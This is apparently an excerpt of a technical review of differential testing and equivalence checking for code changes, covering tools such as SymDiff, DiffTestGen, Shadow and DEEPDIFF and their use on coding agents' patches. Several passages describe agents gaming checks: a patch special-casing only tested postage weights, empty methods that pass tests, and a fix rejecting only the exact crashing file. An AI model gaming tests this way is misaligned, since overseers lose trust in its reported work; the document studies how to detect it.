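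With a correct postage patch, the old and new versions differ whenever w > 500, but with the gamed patch they differ only when w is 600, 750 or 900. Anyone who has read the task can see that the second set of differences is wrong, even though the gamed patch did no damage on K. A reader can spot missing changes from a complete description of the differences, but not from a sample of inputs on which the versions agree.

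Complete descriptions are hard to get because symbolic execution works poorly on loops with no fixed limit, recursive functions and some kinds of arithmetic. The 2008 method avoids part of the difficulty by replacing unchanged code with placeholders. Glock and colleagues tested their newer tool on 141 pairs of Java programs. It correctly settled 61% of them with a ten-second limit and 74% with an hour, while the best of three earlier tools reached 67% in an hour. The programs in Sarker and colleagues' experiments were 8 to 64 lines long, far smaller than the projects that coding agents usually work on.

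A partial comparison of two versions can still be useful. In *Partition-Based Regression Verification*, Böhme, Oliveira and Roychoudhury start from one test input and work out a whole group of inputs for which the versions agree, or one for which they differ, before moving on to another group. If time runs out, the results for the finished groups still hold.

In their example, the old program returns its input i if i is positive and 0 otherwise, and the new one adds 1 to i first. Both return 0 for negative whole numbers, but the new program returns i + 1 instead of i for positive numbers, and 1 instead of 0 at zero. Tests at −1 and 1 run every path through both programs and reveal the difference for positive numbers, but they miss the difference at zero. If the developer meant to change the results only for positive numbers, the new result at zero is a regression.

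Another approach is to prove something weaker than equivalence. *SymDiff* (Lahiri, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2012) describes a tool that translates programs from languages such as C and C# into a common language and compares them there. Lahiri's 2015 tutorial calls equivalence too strong a requirement, because most software changes are meant to alter behaviour. SymDiff can instead check assertions, which are conditions that should hold at certain points in a program, such as a position lying inside an array. If an input violates no assertion in the old version, it must violate none in the new one.

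Lahiri's example is a faulty function for copying text, which reads a character before checking that it has space left. The fix swaps the two steps. SymDiff proves automatically that the swap causes no new memory errors. This proof doesn't require information about how much memory the function has available, but proving the function safe outright would. Lahiri also reports that SymDiff found several bugs in a production compiler for Microsoft's .NET platform when the team compared the compiler's output across versions and processor types. But this weaker check covers only what the assertions describe. The postage program has no assertion that a parcel of 7 grams costs $2, so a wrong price would pass.

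Language models can now help with these proofs. Charalambous and colleagues have a model propose a "contract" for the old version of a function, which states what the function needs and part of what it guarantees. A verifier checks the contract against the old code and rejects wrong guesses, so the proof doesn't depend on trusting the model. Their checker also works without contracts. They tested it on a benchmark of 272 pairs of C programs, and among the pairs it could decide, it never classified two different programs as equivalent. It also found nine pairs that the benchmark wrongly labels as equivalent. Sarker and colleagues had separately found five such pairs, in which the programs differ only when a number grows too large for its variable, a difference that is evidently easy to overlook even in short programs.

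### Choosing what to observe

Both tests and proofs depend on what O includes and on whether O is the same each time a program runs. Chaki, Gurfinkel and Strichman (2012) point out that a program whose output varies, for instance because it runs several threads at once, is not even equivalent to itself under the standard definition.

One remedy is to treat the source of the variation as part of the input, by giving both versions the same random seed, clock time and replies from outside services. The order in which threads run is harder to control. Hu and colleagues discard every test whose result varies, which removes many false alarms but can also hide real regressions. If a patch makes two threads interfere once in every ten runs, repeating the test will often give a different result, and the tool will discard the evidence. Running each version many times and comparing how often each result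 appears would keep that evidence, but it would take much more computation.

A tester can also observe too little of a program's behaviour. Glock and colleagues' tool assumes that all of a program's effects show up in the value it returns or the errors it raises. Suppose the postage function also records each sale in a ledger, and a patch removes that step. The prices would still match, so the tool would miss that sales are no longer recorded. Comparing everything the program does would reveal the problem but would also flag harmless changes, such as new wording in a log message. Strichman and Godlin listed choosing which variables to compare among the challenges for their method.

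Charalambous and colleagues compare only what the rest of the program uses. In their example, a function should reduce both the width and the height of a box, but the old version reduces only the width. The code that calls this function reads only the width. Comparing the whole box flags the correct repair as a difference, while comparing only the width shows that the caller gets the same result as before. This method is safe only if the tester knows every caller, because another project that uses the function might rely on the height.

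Many proofs also don't establish whether a program finishes. Sayedoff and Strichman use a common definition called partial equivalence, which requires two functions to give the same output only on inputs for which both finish. A function that never finishes is therefore partially equivalent to every other function. Charalambous and colleagues' guarantee likewise does not cover a patch that makes a program hang. An ordinary test with a time limit would catch a hang on any input it ran.

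### Faults in the old program

Even a complete proof of equivalence establishes only that the new program is as good as the old one. Amrollahi and colleagues give the example of Java's standard binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range to search. It calculated the midpoint by adding two positions, and in a very large list the sum could be too big for its variable. The error survived for nearly a decade. A comparison of two releases that both contained the error would have shown perfect agreement.

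Faults that the task doesn't mention also make it harder to say which inputs belong in K. The versions agree if an agent leaves such a fault alone but diverge if it repairs the fault, so the repair looks like a regression. Charalambous and colleagues deal with this by requiring agreement only where the old version already behaved acceptably, which they call conditional equivalence. Their tool counts problems such as memory errors and division by zero as unacceptable. Sarker and Lahiri use crashes similarly. Neither method helps when the old program returns a wrong answer without crashing or triggering such an error, because nothing marks that answer as wrong.

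In another OpenSC repair, the comparison flags the developers' own fix. The old code called a function and, if the result was 0, released memory that it went on to use, which caused the reported vulnerability. If the result was negative, signalling an error, the old code carried on without crashing. With the condition corrected, the new code keeps the memory when the result is 0 and stops with an error when it is negative. Sarker and Lahiri's rule puts negative results in K because the old program did not crash on them, so the comparison reports the new error as a divergence. They therefore treat a divergence as a reason for a developer to inspect the witness input and decide whether the change was intentional.

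## Whether the inputs exercise the change

A developer can inspect a witness input only if somebody finds one. Suppose a program always responds to the same input in the same way. An input that runs none of the lines changed by a patch, in either version, will then give the same result in both, because the computer follows identical instructions. Agreement on a thousand such inputs would reveal nothing about the change. Test adequacy is the study of when a set of tests is good enough, and for a code change it starts with whether the tests run the changed code.

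The inputs often don't exercise the change. *Testability First!* (2019) cites research on seven open-source Java projects in which tests covered, on average, only about 30% of the methods that turned out to contain defects.

### Reach, disturb and carry

To expose a fault, an input has to reach the faulty code, cause an error in the program's state there (such as a wrong value in a variable), and make that error affect something the tester observes. Textbooks call these steps reachability, infection and propagation.

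Suppose the post office has raised its prices and also charges at least $8 for express delivery. A later patch accidentally moves the boundary between the two ordinary prices from 500 grams to 400:

```python
def postage(grams, express):
    price = 2 if grams <= 400 else 5   # the old version had 500
    if express:
        price = max(price, 8)
    return price
```

Every call to this function reaches the changed line, but only some calls reveal the mistake.

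| Parcel | `price` after the changed line (old, new) | Final result (old, new) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 grams, ordinary | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| 450 grams, express | 2, 5 | 8, 8 |
| 450 grams, ordinary | 2, 5 | 2, 5 |

The old and new versions compute different intermediate values for the 450-gram express parcel, but the $8 minimum then makes their final prices the same. Only ordinary parcels from 401 to 500 grams are witness inputs, meaning inputs for which the two versions give different results.

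Whether a disturbance is detected also depends on what the tester observes. *Shadow Symbolic Execution for Testing Software Patches* (Kuchta, Palikareva and Cadar, 2018) describes a faulty patch to `cut`, a Unix tool that extracts parts of each line of a text. On one input, the old and new versions both print `abc`, but the new version also accesses memory outside the space it reserved. Comparing the printed output misses this error, but a memory checker reports it.

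### Coverage and mutation scores

Line coverage, also called statement coverage, is the share of a program's executable lines that the tests run. Branch coverage is the share of possible outcomes at its decision points, such as the true and false sides of an `if`, that the tests take. Both measure only whether tests reach the code. In the postage example, a tester could try parcels of 100 and 600 grams, each by ordinary post and by express. These four tests achieve 100% line and branch coverage, and the two versions give the same output on all of them.

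The mutation score measures more than whether the tests reach the code. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, and plants one small fault in each, such as a changed constant, a reversed condition or a deleted call. The score is the share of mutants that the tests detect. For a test to detect a mutant, it has to run the faulty code, the fault has to change the program's state, and that change has to affect something the test checks. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can detect them. Researchers try to leave these out of the count, but no procedure can identify all of them, because program equivalence is undecidable.

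In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), Inozemtseva and Holmes examined how well coverage predicts the mutation score. They took five Java systems, the largest with 724,000 lines of code, and drew 31,000 random subsets of the developers' tests, in fixed sizes of three tests or more. Subsets with higher coverage detected more mutants, but they also tended to contain more tests. Among subsets of the same size, the correlation was low to moderate, and stricter kinds of coverage did not predict the score any better. They concluded that coverage helps to find under-tested parts of a program but is a poor target.

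That experiment used planted faults. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, collected 357 real bugs from five Java programs. They built 480 pairs of test suites that differed only in that one suite had a new or stronger test that exposed the bug. In 258 of the pairs, more than half, this test did not increase line coverage, so line coverage could not distinguish the suite that caught the bug from the one that missed it.

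Detecting mutants correlated more strongly with detecting real bugs than line coverage did, and the correlation held independently of coverage. Just and colleagues found that 73% of the bugs were coupled to mutants, meaning roughly that tests good enough to detect certain mutants would also detect the bug. Another 10% would need new or improved kinds of mutants, and the remaining 17% had no such link.

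Other studies disagree about how far to trust coverage or mutation scores. *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014) points out that developers usually want to judge the one suite they have and seldom compare several for the same program. It found that line coverage predicted the mutation score better than the other kinds of coverage did across many open-source projects. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) summarises research by Kochhar and colleagues on real bugs. Coverage correlated moderately with test effectiveness in one large system and strongly in another, but across projects it did not correlate significantly with the number of bugs found after release. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) cites a finding by Papadakis and colleagues that even the link between mutation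 score and real-bug detection largely disappeared among suites of the same size.

All this research concerns faults that nobody designed to escape the tests, so even a high mutation score is weak protection against an agent that can see the tests and game them.

### Random inputs

The simplest way to get more inputs is random fuzzing, in which a program generates them in bulk. Fuzzing requires no understanding of the change, but it is likely to miss a fault that only a narrow range of inputs triggers, as the sampling formula in the previous section shows. It also works poorly when most random inputs are invalid or ambiguous, the problem that made Csmith so complex.

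The experiment by Just and colleagues also lets us compare random inputs with more selective ones. Three tools generated tests that passed on the fixed version of each program, and a test counted as detecting the bug if it failed on the faulty version. This amounts to a differential test with the human-written fix as the reference.

| Tool | How it generates tests | Average tests per suite | Suites that detected the bug |
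|---|---|---|---|
| EvoSuite | Searches for tests that cover more branches or detect more mutants | 68 | 22.3% |
| Randoop | Calls the program's methods in random sequences | 6,929 | 18.0% |
| JCrasher | Tries random inputs and looks for crashes | 47,928 | 0.6% |

EvoSuite did slightly better than Randoop with about a hundredth as many tests. JCrasher generated the most tests, but they were by far the least useful, presumably because most of the bugs produced wrong results without a crash. The researchers gave all three tools some help in reaching the faulty code by telling them which classes (units of Java code) the fix had modified.

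### Working out inputs from the two versions

Palikareva, Kuchta and Cadar (2016) observe in *Shadow of a Doubt* that even tests developers write for a patch often exercise the same behaviour in both versions. For example, if a patch changes `if (x > 10)` to `if (x > 20)`, tests with x = 0 and x = 30 take both sides of the branch but miss the change, because the versions behave differently only when x is between 11 and 20.

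Their method, shadow symbolic execution, works out such inputs from the code. Ordinary symbolic execution, which the previous section described, splits into two paths at each `if`, one for each outcome. The shadow method runs the old and new versions together, so each `if` can split into four:

| | New condition true | New condition false |
|---|---|---|
| Old condition true | x > 20 | x from 11 to 20 |
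| Old condition false | Impossible | x ≤ 10 |

The versions take different paths only when one condition is true and the other is false. This happens when x is from 11 to 20, so the tool uses a constraint solver to find a number in that range. It then explores what the new version does after the paths split, within a time limit. It runs both real programs on the inputs it found and compares their outputs, exit codes and memory errors.

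The method can find differences that a person would easily overlook. In another example by Kuchta and colleagues, a patch changes `y = x - 1` to `y = x + 1` before the program checks whether y is greater than 7. The new version normally gives the larger y, but if x is −2,147,483,648, the smallest number the variable can hold, subtracting 1 can wrap around to the largest positive number. The old version then passes the check and the new one fails it.

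Kuchta and colleagues tested their tool, Shadow, on 16 patches to Coreutils, a collection of standard Unix programs. Each patch was known to have introduced at least one bug. Before generating any inputs, they ran the project's existing tests on both versions and compared the results. The comparison revealed differences for ten patches, and for four of those, a bug caused at least one difference. This is encouraging for differential testing because it required no new inputs. The inputs Shadow generated then exposed bugs in two more patches.

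The old and new versions often took different paths through the code but still produced the same output. For one patch to `seq`, which prints sequences of numbers, Shadow generated about 54,800 inputs on which the paths should differ. The researchers had time to rerun only about 6% of them, and none of those produced a visible difference.

Shadow is built on KLEE, a general symbolic execution tool that explores the new version regardless of what the patch changed. With the same time limits, Shadow found visible differences in 14 of 18 cases and KLEE in five. But existing tests that already reached the patches accounted for 11 of Shadow's 14, so much of its advantage came from starting with those tests.

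That is also the method's main weakness, since it needs at least one such input to start from. A person also has to mark in the code how the old and new versions correspond, which took a few minutes to a few hours per patch. Shadow looks for changes in the path through the code, so it can miss a patch that only alters a printed value, such as a price of $6 instead of $5.

### Inputs from language models

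Language models can write tests from unannotated code. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen had 11 models write more than 100,000 tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs. Given the fixed code, models whose tests had higher average branch coverage also caught more of the bugs (a correlation of 0.86), and mutation score was an equally good predictor. Both measures were weak predictors within a single model's output. The number of tests was only weakly related to the number of bugs caught.

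When the models saw the faulty code instead, coverage was almost no help in predicting which tests would expose the bug. One reason is that a model may mistake the faulty behaviour for the intended behaviour. In one case, a method was supposed to treat the text "abc" as equal to the same text stored in a different type of object, but the faulty version did not. A model shown the correct code wrote a test requiring the two to be equal, but when shown the faulty code, it wrote one requiring them to be unequal.

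This matters less for differential testing, which can use a test's input and ignore its expected result. Both of those tests use the same input, so running it on the old and new versions exposes the difference regardless of their expected results.

In *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026) made small changes to the behaviour of short programs and asked eight models to write tests for the changed versions. Of 119,163 tests, 23,977 failed, and 99% of the failing tests ran the changed code and passed on the original program. Those tests were wrong for the changed programs because the models had evidently expected the original behaviour, but each one contains a witness input, on which the two versions behave differently.

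Although the models wrote slightly more tests for the changed programs than for the originals (13.9 on average, up from 13.2), branch coverage fell from 76% to 61%. The decline may be exaggerated, because Haroon and colleagues kept only programs for which a model's first set of tests had all passed.

### DiffTestGen

In real projects, a model may lack the information needed to reach the changed code. The patch may alter an internal function that outside code isn't supposed to call, so a test has to reach it through a public function. Hu and colleagues built DiffTestGen to give the model this information.

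DiffTestGen first lists the functions that a pull request changed and sorts them into public and internal ones, using the project's documentation or, failing that, Python's naming conventions. It separately handles special methods, which Python runs through operations such as calling an object. For a public function, it gives the model the line of code that imports it and a description of the class it belongs to. For an internal function, it builds a call graph, a map of which functions call each other, and traces the changed function's callers back to public functions, which serve as entry points. It keeps the shortest route from each entry point and gives the model the details of up to five. For instance, a patch to the data-checking library marshmallow changed the internal function `_run_validator`, and one entry point was the public function `validate`.

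The model receives this information along with the patch and, if there is room, the old and new code. It then writes about 20 tests intended to expose differences. DiffTestGen returns any test that isn't valid Python or that calls an internal function directly, and the model has up to five attempts to correct it. The tool then runs the tests on both versions and again allows up to five attempts to fix errors. A test needs to run successfully on only one version, because an error in just one version may be the kind of difference the tests are meant to expose.

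DiffTestGen next measures how much of the change the tests ran. Its measure, union coverage, counts changed lines in both versions:

union coverage = (changed lines run in the old version + changed lines run in the new version) / (all changed lines in the old version + all changed lines in the new version)

Suppose a patch removes four lines and adds six, and a test runs three of the removed lines in the old version and three of the added lines in the new one. The test's union coverage is (3 + 3) / (4 + 6), or 60%. Counting the old version is particularly useful for catching an agent that deletes a feature, because the deleted lines aren't in the new version and coverage of the new code alone can't show that the tests missed them.

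If the tests still haven't run some of the changed lines, DiffTestGen picks the earlier test that came closest to reaching them. It adds comments to the code marking which lines are covered and which still need to be, then asks the model for more tests. It repeats this until coverage reaches 100% or stops improving.

Hu and colleagues tried DiffTestGen on 439 pull requests from four Python projects. The pull requests changed 11.8 lines on average. They compared DiffTestGen with Testora, an earlier tool that looks for differences between versions and then classifies them as intended or unintended by the developers. Because DiffTestGen generates extra tests in later rounds, they also ran Testora with 100 initial tests per pull request instead of 20. Two further variants each added just one of DiffTestGen's main components to Testora. All the tools and variants used GPT-5 mini.

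| Method | Tests generated | Average union coverage | Pull requests with a difference exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testora | 14,129 | 77.1% | 251 |
| Testora with more tests | 66,948 | 80.7% | 277 |
| Testora with coverage feedback | 14,988 | 80.7% | 261 |
| Testora with entry points and other access information | 14,120 | 85.8% | 330 |
| DiffTestGen | 15,055 | 92.7% | 350 |

Telling the model how to reach the changed code helped far more than writing more tests. This information exposed differences in 79 more pull requests than Testora alone, with almost exactly the same number of tests. Writing nearly five times as many tests without it added only 26 pull requests. Coverage feedback added ten on its own and 20 when the model also had this information, probably because the model then had better tests to improve.

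Running more tests may not help if they all contain the same mistake. For a one-line change to the machine-learning library Keras, both versions of Testora imported the changed function incorrectly, so every test they wrote for it stopped with an import error. The sampling formula doesn't account for this, because it assumes that each new input is an independent chance of finding a difference.

Once tests reached the changed code, having more of them helped somewhat. Testora with more tests had the same average coverage as Testora with coverage feedback, but it exposed differences in 16 more pull requests. A smaller comparison, on 34 pull requests, also shows that reaching the change isn't enough. With GPT-4o mini, ChaCo, a tool that writes tests for uncovered lines, had 52.0% union coverage and DiffTestGen had 64.5%, but each exposed differences in 21 pull requests. With GPT-5 mini, DiffTestGen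 exposed differences in 28.

In 69 of the 439 pull requests, neither DiffTestGen nor either version of Testora found a difference. Most of these changes tidied the code, improved type information or had little effect on behaviour, so there may have been nothing to find. Hu and colleagues included only pull requests that changed at most three non-test source files, and the projects were popular and well documented, whereas agents may make larger changes to code with less documentation.

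High union coverage also doesn't reveal a missing fix, because union coverage can direct tests only to code that changed. The gamed postage patch from the previous section added a special case for parcels of 600, 750 and 900 grams. A single test at 600 grams runs all the added code and shows the price rise that the task requested. The feedback loop would then stop, although 497 other weights still have the old price.

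DiffTestGen cost an average of $0.041 and took about 16 minutes per pull request. Testora cost $0.018 and took nine minutes, while the version with more tests cost $0.045 and took 25 minutes. A team could afford to run DiffTestGen on every change, though the wait might be inconvenient.

Most of the differences DiffTestGen found were intended, as one would expect when developers set out to change something. To see how many were regressions, Hu and colleagues took the 70 pull requests for which only DiffTestGen had exposed a difference. They sampled up to five tests from each and gave them to Testora's classifier, which flagged seven pull requests as regressions. They inspected only those seven by hand and confirmed five, two of which developers had already found and fixed. The other 63 may include regressions that the classifier missed.

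## Experiments with the old program as the reference

Most of the differences DiffTestGen exposed were changes the developers wanted, so its results don't show how well a comparison detects mistakes. Researchers avoided this problem in two controlled experiments from 2026 by deciding in advance which behaviour should stay the same. In one, language models rewrote programs whose behaviour shouldn't change. In the other, patches had to stop a crash without changing any other behaviour.

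### Rewrites that should change nothing

Refactoring means restructuring code, usually to make it simpler or faster, without changing what it does. Any difference between the old and new programs' behaviour on a valid input is therefore a mistake. Dristi and Dwyer (2026) used this to check refactorings by six language models in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*.

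The programs came from three collections of Python exercises: all 164 functions in HumanEval, 100 functions from MBPP and 100 complete programs from APPS. Each model rewrote every program twice, once to make it faster and once to make it simpler. Both prompts told the model to return the original code if it could not make the change safely. Of the 4,368 rewrites, Dristi and Dwyer discarded those that didn't compile or ran out of time, which left 3,538. They ran each remaining rewrite and its original on generated inputs, 2,000 for functions and 1,000 for complete programs. They counted a rewrite as wrong if any output differed.

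The inputs came from Atheris, a fuzzer that produces raw bytes without regard to which inputs are valid for the program. Suppose a function is meant to receive a sorted list and the list's length. Random bytes would mostly give it unsorted lists and wrong lengths. A faster rewrite might use binary search, which works only on sorted lists, so an unsorted list could make a correct rewrite look wrong.

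Dristi and Dwyer had already solved this problem for the same exercises in *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics* (2025). They used GPT-4 to write rules for turning bytes into valid inputs, given each exercise's description and an example input. For the function above, the rules would sort the elements and set the second argument to the size of the list. The researchers checked all the rules by hand, and the 2026 experiment reused them.

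A team could hardly check input rules by hand for every change to a real project. *DIFUZZI* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) describes a tool that automates this step. A model writes the input generator. The tool then checks that the generator compiles, that it handles 100 random byte strings without an error, and that the original program accepts every resulting input. If a check fails, the model gets the error messages and tries again, for up to three attempts in all. In the paper's tests, only 8 of about 459,000 inputs made the original program fail. But a program can accept an input it was never meant to handle. For example, a binary search given an unsorted list usually returns a wrong answer without any error, so these checks would let it through.

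Overall, 933 of the 3,538 rewrites (26%) behaved differently from the original. GPT-4o had the lowest rate, at 19%, and Mistral's Codestral had the highest, at 35%.

| Collection | Average tests per exercise | Rewrites compared | Behaved differently | Of those, passed every existing test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.7 | 1,507 | 333 (22.1%) | 69 (20.7%) |
| MBPP | 3.0 | 766 | 194 (25.3%) | 42 (21.6%) |
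| APPS | 21.2 | 1,265 | 406 (32.1%) | 91 (22.4%) |

The existing tests missed 202 of the 933 wrong rewrites, or about 22%. Someone who sees only that the tests pass needs to know what share of passing rewrites behaved differently from the original. That share is about 7% if the 2,605 rewrites that matched the originals also passed the tests, which they presumably did because the originals are the exercises' own reference solutions.

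APPS has seven times as many tests per exercise as MBPP, yet its tests missed a slightly larger share of the wrong rewrites. Dristi and Dwyer suspect that many of the extra tests follow the same paths through the code. The APPS programs are also more complex, so there is more to test. About 26% of rewrites were wrong, whether the goal was to simplify the program or to speed it up.

The 26% excludes the 830 discarded rewrites, many of which would have been useless to users, and rewrites that differ from the original only on rare inputs. But all six models are old and far weaker than current ones, and they had only one attempt. A modern agent can run the original program, test its own rewrite and correct it. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the tests than about how often today's agents break programs.

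### Newer agents and larger refactorings

Several newer studies use stronger agents on real projects, but they check behaviour by running tests and don't compare the two versions directly.

*SWE-Refactor* (Xu, Yang and Chen, 2026) collects 1,099 refactorings that developers made in 18 Java projects. A rewrite succeeds if it compiles, passes the project's tests and is found to contain the requested kind of refactoring by a separate tool that analyses the code's structure. On a sample of 200 tasks, an agent running GPT-5.1-Codex succeeded on 151. It completed 138 of the 167 single-step refactorings but only 13 of the 33 that combined two steps, such as extracting part of a method and moving it to another class. In most of its failures, the agent did only part of the refactoring or made a different change from the one requested.

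Running the old and new versions side by side would not reveal many of those failures. GPT-4o mini, an older model in the same study, produced 537 rewrites that compiled and passed the tests, but 99 of them failed the structural check. For DeepSeek-V3, 97 of 554 such rewrites failed it. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* that refactoring has a structural goal as well as preserving behaviour. Dristi and Dwyer's experiment checked only whether behaviour was preserved, so a model that returned the original code got full marks.

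Some of the failed rewrites that Xu and colleagues examined contained empty methods that passed the tests. If the agent replaced the original code with an empty method, the program has lost some behaviour, and comparing the old and new versions on a suitable input will show the difference. A comparison would not catch an empty method that the agent added while keeping the original code if nothing calls that method, because the two versions behave identically.

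Agents do break working code in large refactorings. *CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) gave agents detailed instructions for 100 refactorings in which developers had changed an average of 2,605 lines across 92 files. GPT-5.2 finished without a major regression in the project's tests on 76% of the tasks, GPT-5.1 Codex Mini on 47% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 43%. Sonnet 4.5 tended to run search-and-replace commands across the whole project, while GPT-5.2 edited each place individually. Sonnet 4.5 also ran the tests more often than GPT-5.2, so frequent testing wasn't enough to prevent the damage. These figures include only damage the tests detected.

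In *SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the best agent completed 41.2% of 170 refactorings in seven programming languages. The most common problem was that an agent changed the central code correctly but didn't update everything that depended on it. Comparing the old and new programs' behaviour would expose an outdated call if an input reached it, but not outdated documentation.

More ambitious refactoring seems to carry more risk. *From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026) analysed 49,240 runs in which an agent refactored C++, Java or Python code, with or without feedback from a code-quality tool. The feedback led the agent to make deeper changes instead of cosmetic ones, and in badly tangled code these caused more regressions. The faults were also more often semantic than syntactic, so a compiler would be less likely to catch them.

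Regressions are still common with current models. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents using models including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra handle a chain of change requests on the same project. For every model, regressions were the most common kind of first failure in a chain, making up 37% to 55% of first failures. Tests protecting existing behaviour failed in 1,251 places, and in 1,111 of these the agent had broken something it had built for an earlier request. The agent could not see the tests for that earlier work and no longer had the conversation in which it did the work. The program from just before the latest request would still contain the working feature, so a comparison with it could detect the damage without the hidden tests.

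### A security patch that should only stop a crash

Repairing a fault is harder to check than refactoring because some behaviour has to change. Sarker and Lahiri's DEEPDIFF therefore compares the two versions only on inputs that do not crash the old one. In simplified form, the old code and the two patches from their OpenSC example differ in one line:

```c
/* old program */
if (map_str2int(name, &n)) return NULL;

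/* developers' patch */
if (map_str2int(name, &n) || n >= COUNT) return NULL;

/* wrong patch */
if (!map_str2int(name, &n) || n >= COUNT - 1) return NULL;
```

The function `map_str2int` converts a name to a number, n, and returns 0 if it succeeds. The program then creates a file and stores it at position n in an array of `COUNT` positions. `return NULL` rejects the name. The developers' patch adds the missing check that n is within the array.

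The wrong patch contains two mistakes. The exclamation mark reverses the first condition, so the program rejects every name it converts successfully. `COUNT - 1` sets the limit one too low, which would exclude the last valid position.

| The name converts to | Old program | Developers' patch | Wrong patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number outside the array | Crash | Rejected | Rejected |
| A valid position | File created | File created | Rejected |

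The reported crash stops because the wrong patch now rejects many names, including the one that caused the crash. None of the project's tests checks what happens to a valid name. If the patch contained only the second mistake, it would be much harder to catch, because it would reject only the names that convert to the last valid position, and the tester would have to try one of those.

DEEPDIFF adds code to the affected function that records a variable's value each time the function writes to it, then compares the records from the two versions. This makes faults easier to detect, because a fault only has to change a variable inside that function, not the program's final output. But the comparison also picks up internal differences that no user would notice.

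The tool tries to remove some of these harmless differences. Memory addresses can change from one run to the next, so it ignores writes that appear to involve them. It also ignores the order of the writes. A patch that renames or adds a variable can still cause a false alarm. These rules may also hide a real fault if the program stores the wrong value through a memory address.

### Where the inputs came from

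The comparison needs inputs that reach the patched code without crashing the old program. Sarker and Lahiri tried several ways to get them.

The simplest method was to alter the input that caused the reported crash. The tool replaced pairs of neighbouring bytes with small values, then tried random changes. It could also look for inputs that fell just short of crashing the program.

Another method was to show Claude Opus 4.6 the crash report, the crashing input and the patched code, and ask it to write inputs.

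In the most elaborate method, the model first read both versions and predicted where they would differ. For each difference, it had to describe the input, its path through each version, and the resulting change in behaviour. The model invented differences much more often when it did not have to describe the paths. Another agent then turned each prediction into an actual input. The tool discarded any input that crashed the old program, wherever the input came from.

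To measure how well this worked, the researchers needed patches known to be right or wrong. They started with the developers' patches for 118 real vulnerabilities in 40 C and C++ projects. They then made altered versions by planting one to three small faults in each patch, such as a reversed condition, an off-by-one limit or a pair of swapped arguments. This produced 496 patches that behaved differently from the developers' versions. Of these, 245 still crashed on the original input, so rerunning that input would be enough to reject them. The other 251 were the wrong patches in the experiment. The 134 acceptable patches were the developers' 118 and 16 altered versions that behaved the same way.

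Running the patched programs on non-crashing inputs and looking only for new crashes or failed builds caught 6% of the wrong patches. Comparing the writes recorded from the old and patched programs on the same inputs caught 64% (about 161 patches), but also flagged 18% of the acceptable patches (about 24). The 6% doesn't measure how many wrong patches the projects' own tests would catch, since those tests also check for wrong results.

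| Source of inputs | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Altering the crashing input | 10% | 6% |
| Model shown the vulnerability and the code | 46% | 16% |
| Model's predicted differences for the patch being checked | 64% | 18% |
| Model's predicted differences for all patches, pooled | 71% | 30% |

Altering the crashing input worked poorly even though the tool compared the two versions in the same way, so most of the improvement from 10% to 64% came from better inputs. Pooling the inputs from all patches caught about 18 more wrong patches but also flagged about 16 more acceptable ones. A team with only one candidate patch would have nothing to pool, although an agent could write several patches.

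### Predicting a difference without running the programs

Sarker and Lahiri got even better results from the model's written predictions when they skipped the comparison and flagged any patch for which the model predicted a difference and described its effect. This caught 79% of the wrong patches, with a false alarm rate of 19%. Requiring at least 12 such predictions eliminated the false alarms but reduced the share of wrong patches caught to 16%.

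Reading the code beat running it, partly because a correct prediction doesn't always lead to a useful input. The model made 3,039 predictions, which yielded 2,898 inputs that didn't crash the old program. Only 1,876 of these (65%) produced a recorded difference when the tool ran both versions. Some of the other predictions were probably wrong. In other cases, the agent may have written the wrong input, or the tool may have ignored the difference.

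The planted faults probably made the patches easier to judge by reading, too. Dristi and Dwyer tested this with 500 pairs of programs. Half paired a reference program with a copy containing one planted edit, and the other half paired a reference program with a separately written program for the same exercise. Three models read each pair and estimated how similarly the programs would behave, while DIFUZZI ran both programs on the same inputs. The table shows how many of the differing pairs each method identified.

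| Method | Planted edits | Separately written programs |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, reading the code | 100% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the code | 100% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder, reading the code | 95% | 51% |
| DIFUZZI, running the code | 100% | 92% |

Dristi and Dwyer suggest that the models may have learned common patterns of planted faults in training. If so, DEEPDIFF's 79% may be too high for patches that agents write themselves. Sarker and Lahiri acknowledge that Claude may have seen some of the vulnerabilities and their fixes in training, since both are public.

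The models were also unreliable when asked for inputs that would make the two programs produce different outputs. For the separately written programs, 86% of Kimi's suggested inputs did so, but only 11% of Qwen's did. Running both programs on each suggested input takes little effort and shows which ones to discard.

DIFUZZI missed 8% of the differences between separately written programs, although the exercises' own tests had exposed them. Most of these exercises had hundreds of tests. So comparing programs on many generated inputs can miss differences that a good test suite catches, and it makes sense to use both.

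### Planted faults and gamed patches

Just and colleagues' study of real bugs showed that planted faults resemble many ordinary programming mistakes. But planted faults can affect unusually many inputs, which makes them easier to find. In the benchmark that Dristi and Dwyer built in 2025, programs with planted edits gave the same output as the original on an average of only 9% of inputs. Programs that GPT-4 had rewritten for speed matched the original on an average of 98.5% of inputs, though that average includes rewrites with no fault. The 9% may be lower than usual because the researchers wanted pairs of programs that look alike but behave differently.

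A more serious limitation is that every wrong patch in the DEEPDIFF experiment began as a real repair. An agent that games a security test might instead add a line that rejects the exact file from the crash report. The reported crash would stop, and the old and new programs would agree on every file that the old one could handle. Other files could still trigger the vulnerability, but DEEPDIFF would pass the patch because it leaves crashing inputs out of the comparison.

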